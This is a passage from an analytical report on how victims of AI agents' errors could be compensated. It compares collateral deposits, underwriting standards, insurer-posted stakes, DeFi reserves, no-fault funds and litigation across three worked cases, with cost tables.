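Suppose an agent pays out $10,000 a day and users have seven days to dispute a payment. At any moment, up to $70,000 of payments could still be disputed, so full cover requires a $70,000 deposit. If locking up money costs the developer 10% a year, the deposit costs $7,000 a year. That is 0.19% of the $3.65 million the agent pays out annually, or $1.73 on a $900 purchase.

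The rough levy in the section on no-fault funds was 0.01%, or about 10 cents on the same purchase. If agents' mistakes cost that little, the developer would be locking up $70,000 to cover about $7 of expected losses a week. Users who check their accounts once a month need about 30 days to notice a mistake, and a window that long would require locking up $300,000.

A smaller deposit saves money and gives up protection against the worst cases first:

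| Deposit | Yearly cost | Repaid if one $900 payment is wrong | Repaid if a day's payments are wrong | Repaid if a week's payments are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $7,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $35,000 | $3,500 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| $1,000 | $100 | 100% | 10% | 1.4% |

A $10,000 deposit seems sensible for ordinary mistakes, which rarely happen all at once, but it would do little for victims if an agent were hijacked and nobody noticed for a week.

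Full collateral has one advantage over insurance, which is that correlated losses can't exhaust it. But in Case 3 the developer would have to lock up $40 million, which would cost $4 million a year, five times the expected loss. A developer with $10 million couldn't post the deposit at all.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) simulates a deposit shared by many claims. Raising the deposit from half the largest possible claim to the full amount cut uncompensated harm by about a quarter. Raising it further didn't reduce uncompensated harm from separate failures and left most of the money idle. It did help when failures were simultaneous, but even a deposit ten times the largest possible claim couldn't fully cover 16 at once.

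Their design suits accidents like the Replit deletion. The agent's operator first tries to restore the data from a backup, and the deposit pays for any remaining harm, up to a cap. The design excludes irreversible transfers, so it wouldn't have helped the owner of Lobstar Wilde, the bot that gave away its tokens.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, is a set of rules for holding and releasing money while an agent does a job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs that put only the agent's fee at risk, such as writing a report, from jobs that put the user's own money at risk. Escrow, in which a neutral account holds the fee until the agent delivers, is enough for the first kind. In the second kind, the user has to hand over money before anyone can check the result, so the standard adds an underwriter, a company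 that promises to cover the loss in return for a premium.

In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy offers a $0.50 fee, and the provider's agent asks for $2. Both sides sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline and what counts as success.
2. The $2 fee goes into escrow.
3. The underwriter assesses the job and asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral.
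4. Once both have paid, either Andy or the underwriter can approve the release of the $10.
5. The provider's agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement. If the exchange was correct, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If not, Andy gets the fee back and can claim the loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit. The provider may forfeit its collateral.

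If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy formally accepts the whole risk. When an AI assistant acts for Andy, it and the underwriter can together release the $10 without a person's approval.

The provider's $1 covers only a tenth of the money at risk, so Andy depends on the underwriter for the rest. The standard allows but doesn't require the underwriter to lock up reserves that pay claims automatically. An underwriter that hasn't done so could itself be judgment-proof.

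The paper tests the standard only in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, where jobs failed 15% of the time on average. When the underwriter estimated each risk perfectly and charged no margin, 45% of users bought cover and the average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. A 10% margin kept it solvent. When the premium was doubled, 13% of users bought cover and the average loss fell by 24%. An underwriter that couldn't detect any risk charged nothing, attracted 82% of users and ended about $67,000 in debt.

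The simulation still counted the users of that bankrupt underwriter as repaid. It also assumed that everyone learns for certain whether each job has failed, so it can't show how well the evaluator would handle a dispute.

The standard's backers have a commercial interest in it. T54 Labs, the startup that publishes its code, manages the risk of agents' payments, and another of the paper's contributors works for Virtuals, which runs a system for agents to trade services. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that T54's founder, Chandler Fang, complained that the financial system can only push all liability back onto a human. His complaint fairly describes the banks' new terms.

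### Stakes posted by insurers

Many small developers couldn't afford a deposit. In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose that insurers post the deposit for them in return for a premium. These insurers could themselves be AI agents. The insurer could read the agent's private logs, so the agent wouldn't have to publish them to prove what it had done. Different insurers could check for different problems, such as hijacking or loose spending limits, and a larger insurer could rely on their approvals when it posted the final deposit.

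A user who loses money posts a small bond to file a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post a larger bond, which the insurer has to match. An outside verifier then decides the dispute, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

Hu and Chen prove that honesty is everyone's best strategy when three conditions hold. The insurer's stake must cover the loss. The agent's own deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by cheating. A valid claim must also be worth pursuing, which they write as 2L + B > F, where L is the loss, B the bond and F the verifier's fee.

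That last formula counts the compensation twice. Suppose the user in Case 1 could recover the $900 and win a $50 bond but had to pay a $1,000 fee. The user would lose money by pursuing the claim, even though the formula is satisfied. The correct condition is L + B > F.

The proof also assumes that the verifier never errs and that the agent chooses whether to cheat. An agent that buys the wrong item by accident gains nothing from it, so a threat that deters cheating may not prevent mistakes. One insurer's stake may also back thousands of agents built on the same model, which could all fail together. Hu and Chen list such failures among the problems still to solve.

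*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) recommends a mixture of liability, insurance and stakes that changes over time. At first, an agent's creator or operator, which Xu calls its sponsor, would be liable for everything the agent did. Xu worries that this would lead sponsors to control their agents too tightly, so insurance and stakes would gradually take over. Insurers would pay victims and then recover the money from the sponsor, the auditors or the agent's stake, and agents with poor records would have to post larger stakes.

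Starting with the sponsor makes sense, but releasing the sponsor later would be a mistake unless the insurance and stakes covered losses in full. Records of past behaviour are currently a weak basis for setting stakes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry of agents on three blockchains and found that most of the registered identities never became active. After it removed unreliable feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid ratings left, compared with 78% on BSC and 87% on Base. Xu also suggests that agents without money could pledge their reputation instead, but an agent's loss of reputation doesn't compensate the victim.

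### Aave's reserve

Aave, the lending protocol that the Kelp DAO theft threatened in April 2026, has a working reserve of this kind. Its Umbrella system covers bad debts, which arise when a borrower's collateral is no longer worth enough to repay the loan. Users can lock up tokens to earn extra income, but they lose some of them if bad debts grow too large. LlamaRisk (2025), a risk adviser that Aave's DAO partly funds, reports that the reserve held about $229 million in dollar-linked tokens and 35,160 ether on December 10, 2025.

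The reserve pays when Aave's programs record a deficit in a covered token that is larger than a buffer. The DAO covers losses up to the buffer. In LlamaRisk's example the buffer is $100,000, so a deficit of $80,000 costs the volunteers nothing and one of $150,000 costs them $50,000. Money locked up for one token can't cover a deficit in another. According to Aave, volunteers have to wait 20 days to withdraw and can still lose money during that time, so they can't leave at the first sign of trouble.

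Aave's activation proposal, *Aave Umbrella*, explains that the designers wanted payment to depend on recorded debts, without a vote. In February 2026, a crash in one token's price pushed the USDC deficit to $51,000, about $50,000 short of the level that would trigger payment, according to *Revenue-indexed deficit offsets for Umbrella* (2026).

The Kelp theft was a much bigger test. The attacker used stolen rsETH tokens as collateral to borrow from Aave. Aave's programs recognise a deficit only when the price they use for the collateral falls, a weakness LlamaRisk had described four months earlier. BeInCrypto's *Aave WETH Suppliers Urged to Withdraw After KelpDAO rsETH Exploit* nevertheless predicted that the reserve would cover the bad debt automatically.

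The right price depended on whether Kelp spread the loss over all rsETH holders or only over those on the affected blockchains. This choice alone changed the loss per token about fivefold, according to the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*. A commenter beneath the report objected that pausing the reserve just as bad debt appeared would turn it into discretionary insurance. In May, Aave used a governance process to change the price and so create the deficit, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). By then the voluntary relief fund had stepped in, and it is unclear whether the reserve's volunteers lost anything.

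Aave's programs only had to compare each loan with the value of its collateral, but people still had to decide what the collateral was worth. With an agent's purchase, people would also have to decide what the user had meant.

### Who decides whether the agent got it wrong?

The simplest answer is to cover only rules that a program can check. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) describes a system in which an agent's provider locks up a reserve behind specific promises, such as never paying more than a set amount or paying only shops on an approved list. Software records each action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, which exposes any later change. A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and posts a bond. If the provider doesn't give the record to an independent verifier within three days, the user wins.

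The program caught 64% of the 709 test runs in which agents had broken a rule, and 80% once the software in two of the three tests recorded the user's permissions explicitly. It also raised a false alarm in about 7% of the runs without a violation. In one false alarm, the user had asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and had typed her address into the chat, but the program flagged the email because her address was not on the approved list. The rates are approximate, because AI models supplied many of the labels and sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

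If a groundless claim succeeds 7.4% of the time, filing claims at random is profitable unless the bond is at least 8% of the payout, or $72 for a $900 payout. Users who know the rules could make more by looking for cases that would trigger a false alarm. They could also trick their own agent into breaking a promise and be paid for it, because the design is based on the principle that an agent should keep its promises whatever it is told.

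A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise can also cheat, by posing as a customer and emptying the reserve before real victims claim. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that this would ruin the provider's reputation, but a provider that can start again under a new name would be less deterred by that.

Bindschaedler and colleagues let a claim succeed unless someone challenges it in time. The challenger wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and loses their own if it is valid. If both bonds are $100 and checking the claim costs $10, a challenge is profitable only when the claim is more than 55% likely to be false. If the bonds are $10, a challenge is never profitable, so small false claims would go through. In their simulation, uncompensated harm rose about fivefold when nobody challenged inflated claims. When challengers colluded, 58% of valid claims failed.

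The Agentic Risk Standard does not specify who the evaluator should be. An evaluator the provider chose would have a reason to approve bad work, and one the underwriter owned would have a reason to reject claims. Hu and Chen's insurer has the same reason to reject claims, though it risks losing its bond if the user persists.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, has human adjudicators approve every payment from its insurance pool. This makes it harder to collect on invented claims, but payment is no longer automatic. If each review cost $80, the figure that *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* used for a typical software company, it would add 9% to the cost of the $900 purchase in Case 1 and cost more than twice as much as the reporter's $31 grocery order.

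## What would each scheme pay in the same three cases?

No single scheme pays the victims well in all three cases. Today, the user in Case 1, who got an unwanted $900 item, would probably recover nothing. In Case 2, the supplier that shipped $180,000 of goods on a false confirmation might recover a tenth of that from the bankrupt firm. The traders in Case 3, who lost $2,000 each, would receive about $375 each if they won a class action. A combination of liability, compulsory insurance and a fund could pay at least 90% of each loss, but in Case 1 only if the agent had broken a written instruction.

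Some of the figures below come from law, fee schedules or the record of a working scheme. The rest rely on assumptions, since nobody has set up a fund or required insurance for AI agents. The fund pays only for errors on a published list, with a $100 deductible and an $85,000 cap modeled on Britain's scam refunds. The deposit is $10,000 in Cases 1 and 2 and the developer's whole $10 million in Case 3. The bankrupt firm's ordinary creditors get 10 cents on the dollar.

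### The unwanted purchase

If the agent paid by debit card, the user can dispute the payment and the bank has to investigate. The bank can't make the user complain to the merchant first (Benton 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). The investigation can take up to 90 days, so the user could get a provisional refund after ten business days and lose it months later, once the bank has shown that the user gave the agent the card.

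JPMorgan Chase now blocks AI agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers share their card with an agent, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). On those cards, the block prevents the loss in Case 1, but it also stops every agent purchase the user wants.

Filing a small claims suit against the developer in California costs $30 to $100, and the wait for a trial is typically one to two months, according to California Courts' *Small claims in California*. The user can't bring a lawyer, can't appeal after losing, and has to collect the money without the court's help. The developer's contract is a bigger obstacle, since it might cap the developer's liability at $240.

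If the contract requires arbitration, the user pays up to $225 to file, under the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026). The arbitrator usually can't make the company repay that fee, so a user who paid the full fee and won $240 would end up $15 better off.

The company has much more to lose. It pays $375 when the user files, $1,400 when the association presents an arbitrator and $500 for a hearing, plus $300 for each hour the arbitrator works. A three-hour case would cost it $3,175 even if it won, so refunding the $900 is cheaper. It can avoid most of these fees by moving the case to small claims court early. A determined user might still get a refund that the law doesn't require, but few people will file a claim.

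The fund and the deposit would both pay quickly, but only if the item did not meet a condition the user had set, such as a price limit. If the user just disliked the result, no scheme would pay.

### The false confirmation

Payment rules don't help the supplier in Case 2, and neither does small claims court, where a business in California can claim at most $6,250. If the supplier's contract with the firm required arbitration, the supplier would pay fees that rise with the size of the claim, under the American Arbitration Association's *Commercial Arbitration Fee Schedule* (2025). The firm's bankruptcy would halt the arbitration anyway.

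The supplier's remaining option is to sue the developer. A trial with expert witnesses would cost the supplier about $171,000 at today's prices, so it would keep only $9,000 if it won in full. If the jury found the supplier 10% at fault for not checking its bank account, and the developer had to pay the rest, the trial would cost the supplier $9,000 more than it recovered.

The firm's bankruptcy trustee could also sue the developer on the firm's behalf. But Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the firm paid $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, which all its creditors would have to share.

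A policy covering the agent's mistakes would pay far more. Xu and colleagues write the insurer's share of a loss S as

(1 − ρ) × min(max(S − D, 0), C),

where D is the deductible, C is the policy's limit and ρ is the share that the policyholder keeps. They also reduce the payment when the agent's log ties it only weakly to the loss. Suppose the log is clear, the deductible is $10,000, the firm keeps 10% and the limit is well above the loss. The insurer then pays 0.9 × $170,000, or $153,000. Normally the firm would owe the other $27,000, but it is bankrupt, so most of that falls on the supplier.

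A deposit suits this case fairly well, because a program can check whether a bank record supports a payment confirmation, as long as the agent sends confirmations in a fixed format. But in Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' design, only people registered in advance can claim. The firm would have to register its suppliers, and even then a $10,000 deposit would cover only 6% of the loss.

### The faulty update

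In Case 3 the developer owes $40 million and has $10 million. Arbitration fees could use up most of that. Under the ordinary consumer schedule, 20,000 claims would cost the developer $7.5 million in filing fees alone, leaving $125 per user. The actual fees would differ because the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) applies when coordinated lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims.

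If the developer had bought a $25 million policy, its own money and the insurance payout would total $35 million, or $1,750 per user before legal costs. This assumes that the policy covers bad trades and that the fault was the developer's own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, because insurers can't yet cover those losses. Three such companies account for over 80% of deployments. With that exclusion, users would again get $500 or less each if the fault were in the underlying model.

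The fund would owe each user $1,900, a total of $38 million. Raising that much from a 0.01% levy would take $380 billion of payments, so a young fund would have to borrow the money.

The developer could copy Bitfinex, the exchange that gave customers tokens for the money it owed them. Each user would get $500 in cash and a $1,500 claim on future profits. Those who sold their claims at half price, as some Bitfinex customers did, would end up with $1,250. The others would get everything back only if the developer, having just spent its last $10 million, earned another $30 million.

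A $10 million deposit would pay the same total as a lawsuit but divide it differently. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' system funds claims in the order users file them, so the first 5,000 users would get their full $2,000 and the other 15,000 would wait for money that might never come. A bankruptcy court would give everyone an equal share. Any scheme that pays automatically needs a rule for dividing a deposit that can't cover every claim.

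### The results side by side

The last column shows whether each row rests on evidence or assumption.

| Case | Scheme | Who pays | Victim gets | Time | What the victim must prove | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: $900 purchase | Payment rules | Nobody | $0 | Up to 90 days | Nothing, but the bank can show that the user let the agent in | Evidence: the law, though untested for agents |
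| | Lawsuit | Developer | $240 at most, less a fee of $30 to $225 | 1–2 months in small claims court | A broken promise or carelessness | Evidence on fees and time; assumed win |
| | Insurance or pool | Nobody | $0 | n/a | n/a | Evidence: policies now on sale |
| | No-fault fund | Levy payers | $800 | About a week | The item broke a written condition | Assumed fund; British evidence on speed |
| | DeFi-style rescue | Nobody | $0 | n/a | n/a | Evidence: past rescues |
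| | Collateral | Developer's deposit | $900 | Days | The agent broke a rule that a program can check | Assumed deposit; tested prototype |
| 2: $180,000 shipment | Payment rules | Nobody | $0 | n/a | n/a | Evidence: the law |
| | Lawsuit | Bankrupt firm | $18,000 | A year or more | It relied on the firm's careless statement | Assumed recovery rate |
| | Insurance or pool | Firm's insurer | $153,000 | A year or more | The firm was liable and the policy covers agents | Assumed policy terms |
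| | No-fault fund | Levy payers | $85,000 | Weeks | It shipped because of the message | Assumed fund |
| | DeFi-style rescue | Nobody | $0 | n/a | n/a | Evidence: past rescues |
| | Collateral | Firm's deposit | $10,000 | Days | No bank record matches the confirmation | Assumed deposit and registration |
| 3: $2,000 per trader | Payment rules | Nobody | $0 | n/a | n/a | Evidence: the law |
| | Lawsuit | Developer | $375 | About 3 years | A broken promise or carelessness | Evidence on lawyers' fees; assumed win |
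| | Insurance or pool | Developer and insurer | $1,750 | About 3 years | The developer was liable | Evidence on limits; assumed cover |
| | No-fault fund | Levy payers | $1,900 | Weeks, if it can borrow | The update was faulty | Assumed fund |
| | DeFi-style rescue | Developer, from later profits | $1,250 to $2,000 | Up to 8 months | Nothing | Bitfinex's record; assumed survival |
| | Collateral | Developer's deposit | $2,000 for 5,000 users, $0 for the rest | Days | The trades broke a price rule | Assumed deposit |

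The amounts alone make the schemes that nobody has built look too good, because they show what those schemes would pay if everything worked. The lawsuit amounts also apply only if the victim wins. The ratings below account for how often each scheme would pay. They are judgements, and the columns on incentives rest more on economic models than on data.

| Scheme | Payment to victims | Developers' incentives | Deployers' incentives | Ease of running |
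|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rules | Poor: cover theft, not mistakes | Poor: developers pay almost nothing | Fair: firms bear losses from their own accounts, but not strangers' losses | Good: banks already handle disputes |
| Lawsuit | Poor: costs exceed most claims | Fair: works on rich developers whose victims sue | Fair: works unless the firm is bankrupt | Poor: slow and expensive |
| Insurance or pool | Fair: only if the company bought cover | Fair: depends on risk-rated premiums | Fair: the same | Fair: no claims history |
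| No-fault fund | Good: quick for listed errors | Poor with a flat levy, good if risk-rated | Poor: developers pay the levy | Fair: must identify agents' payments |
| DeFi-style rescue | Poor: needs a rich volunteer | Poor: depends on the developer's goodwill | Poor: nobody rescues small firms' victims | Poor: improvised each time |
| Collateral | Fair: fast, but limited to the deposit | Good: even a poor developer has money at stake | Good, if the deployer posts it | Fair: cheap to check, expensive to fund |

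Collateral can also prevent losses by keeping risky providers out. In the simulation that Hua, Peng and colleagues ran for the Agentic Risk Standard, the system cut failures by 12% to 23%, mainly because some risky providers refused to post collateral and their jobs didn't go ahead. Their model gives providers no way to become more careful, so the simulation doesn't test whether posting collateral improves an agent.

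### Testing a combination

Under the combination tested here, a user who has set a spending limit bears 10% of a loss, up to $200, and a user who hasn't set one bears half. The agent's developer owes the user the rest, and a business that deploys an agent owes outsiders for the losses the agent causes them. Both owe this even if they weren't careless, but only for errors on the fund's list, which includes false confirmations and trades caused by a faulty update.

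Developers must carry insurance of $500 per user for any one event, which comes to $10 million in Case 3. A small deployer must carry $250,000. If the insurance is too small or the company never bought it, the fund pays the victims and then pursues whoever caused the loss.

This resembles Xu's proposal in *The Agent Economy*, but without releasing the operator from liability later on.

| Case | Likely payment today | Payment under the combination | Who pays under the combination |
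|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $810 if the item broke a written instruction, otherwise $0 | Developer |
| 2 | $18,000 | $180,000 | Firm's insurer, or the fund if the firm had no policy |
| 3 | $375, after winning a class action | $1,800 | Insurer $10 million, fund $26 million |

In Case 1, the saving comes from not holding a hearing. If handling costs were 20% of the refund, as in Britain, the claim would cost about $160 to process, compared with $3,400 in fees for a three-hour arbitration. In Case 2, some firms would illegally go uninsured. If one in seven did, as among American drivers, the fund would pay the $180,000 in one of every seven such cases and recover perhaps $18,000 as a creditor of the bankrupt firm.

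In Case 3 the fund could take the developer's own $10 million, which would leave it $16 million short. Spread over 10 million accounts, about as many as Meta's Muse gained in its first month and a half, the shortfall would be $1.60 per account.

The combination improves the developer's incentives more than it improves victims' payments. In the earlier example, a disastrous update has a 2% chance of happening each year, and staged releases (to 1% of users first) would limit its damage to $400,000. A developer that stands to lose only its $10 million saves $192,000 a year by staging releases. Under the combination, the premium, a risk-rated levy and the threat of recourse would together cost it $720,000 a year without staged releases and about $7,000 with them, so it would save about $713,000. With a flat levy, it would save around $393,000.

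These savings depend on insurers and the fund checking how developers release updates. Yao suggests insurers could use logs of what users and agents did to charge less for agents with recognised safeguards.

Like a small deductible, the user's 10% share does little to encourage care. The penalty for having no spending limit encourages it more. In the earlier example, setting a limit takes $5 of effort and would now save the user $9.50 a year.

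In the same example, each user's agent today costs society about $115 a year in losses and precautions, of which $40 comes from the risk of a faulty update. With the safeguard, the spending limit and staged releases, this falls to about $47, including handling costs at the British rate. If running the scheme cost as much as it paid out, the total would be about $55. The developer would pass on most of its costs, so a subscription might rise by about $3.50 a month. These totals assume that staged releases cost nothing and that the invented loss rates are right.

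The fund's biggest weakness is a failure that several developers share. If a fault in one underlying model hit ten developers like the one in Case 3, the fund would need $260 million at once, or $360 million if insurers had excluded such failures. The model's developer is likely to be a much richer company, but its contracts with the smaller developers cap its liability at twelve months' fees, so the fund would need its own legal claim against the company to recover more than that.

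Paying outsiders in full also invites fraud. A firm heading for bankruptcy could have its agent send a false confirmation to a friendly supplier, then split the $180,000 with the supplier and resell the goods. The insurer would need delivery records and proof that the two companies were unconnected, so payment could take months instead of weeks. Making suppliers bear 10% of the loss would encourage them to check their bank accounts before shipping, but it wouldn't stop this fraud, because the pair would still collect $162,000.
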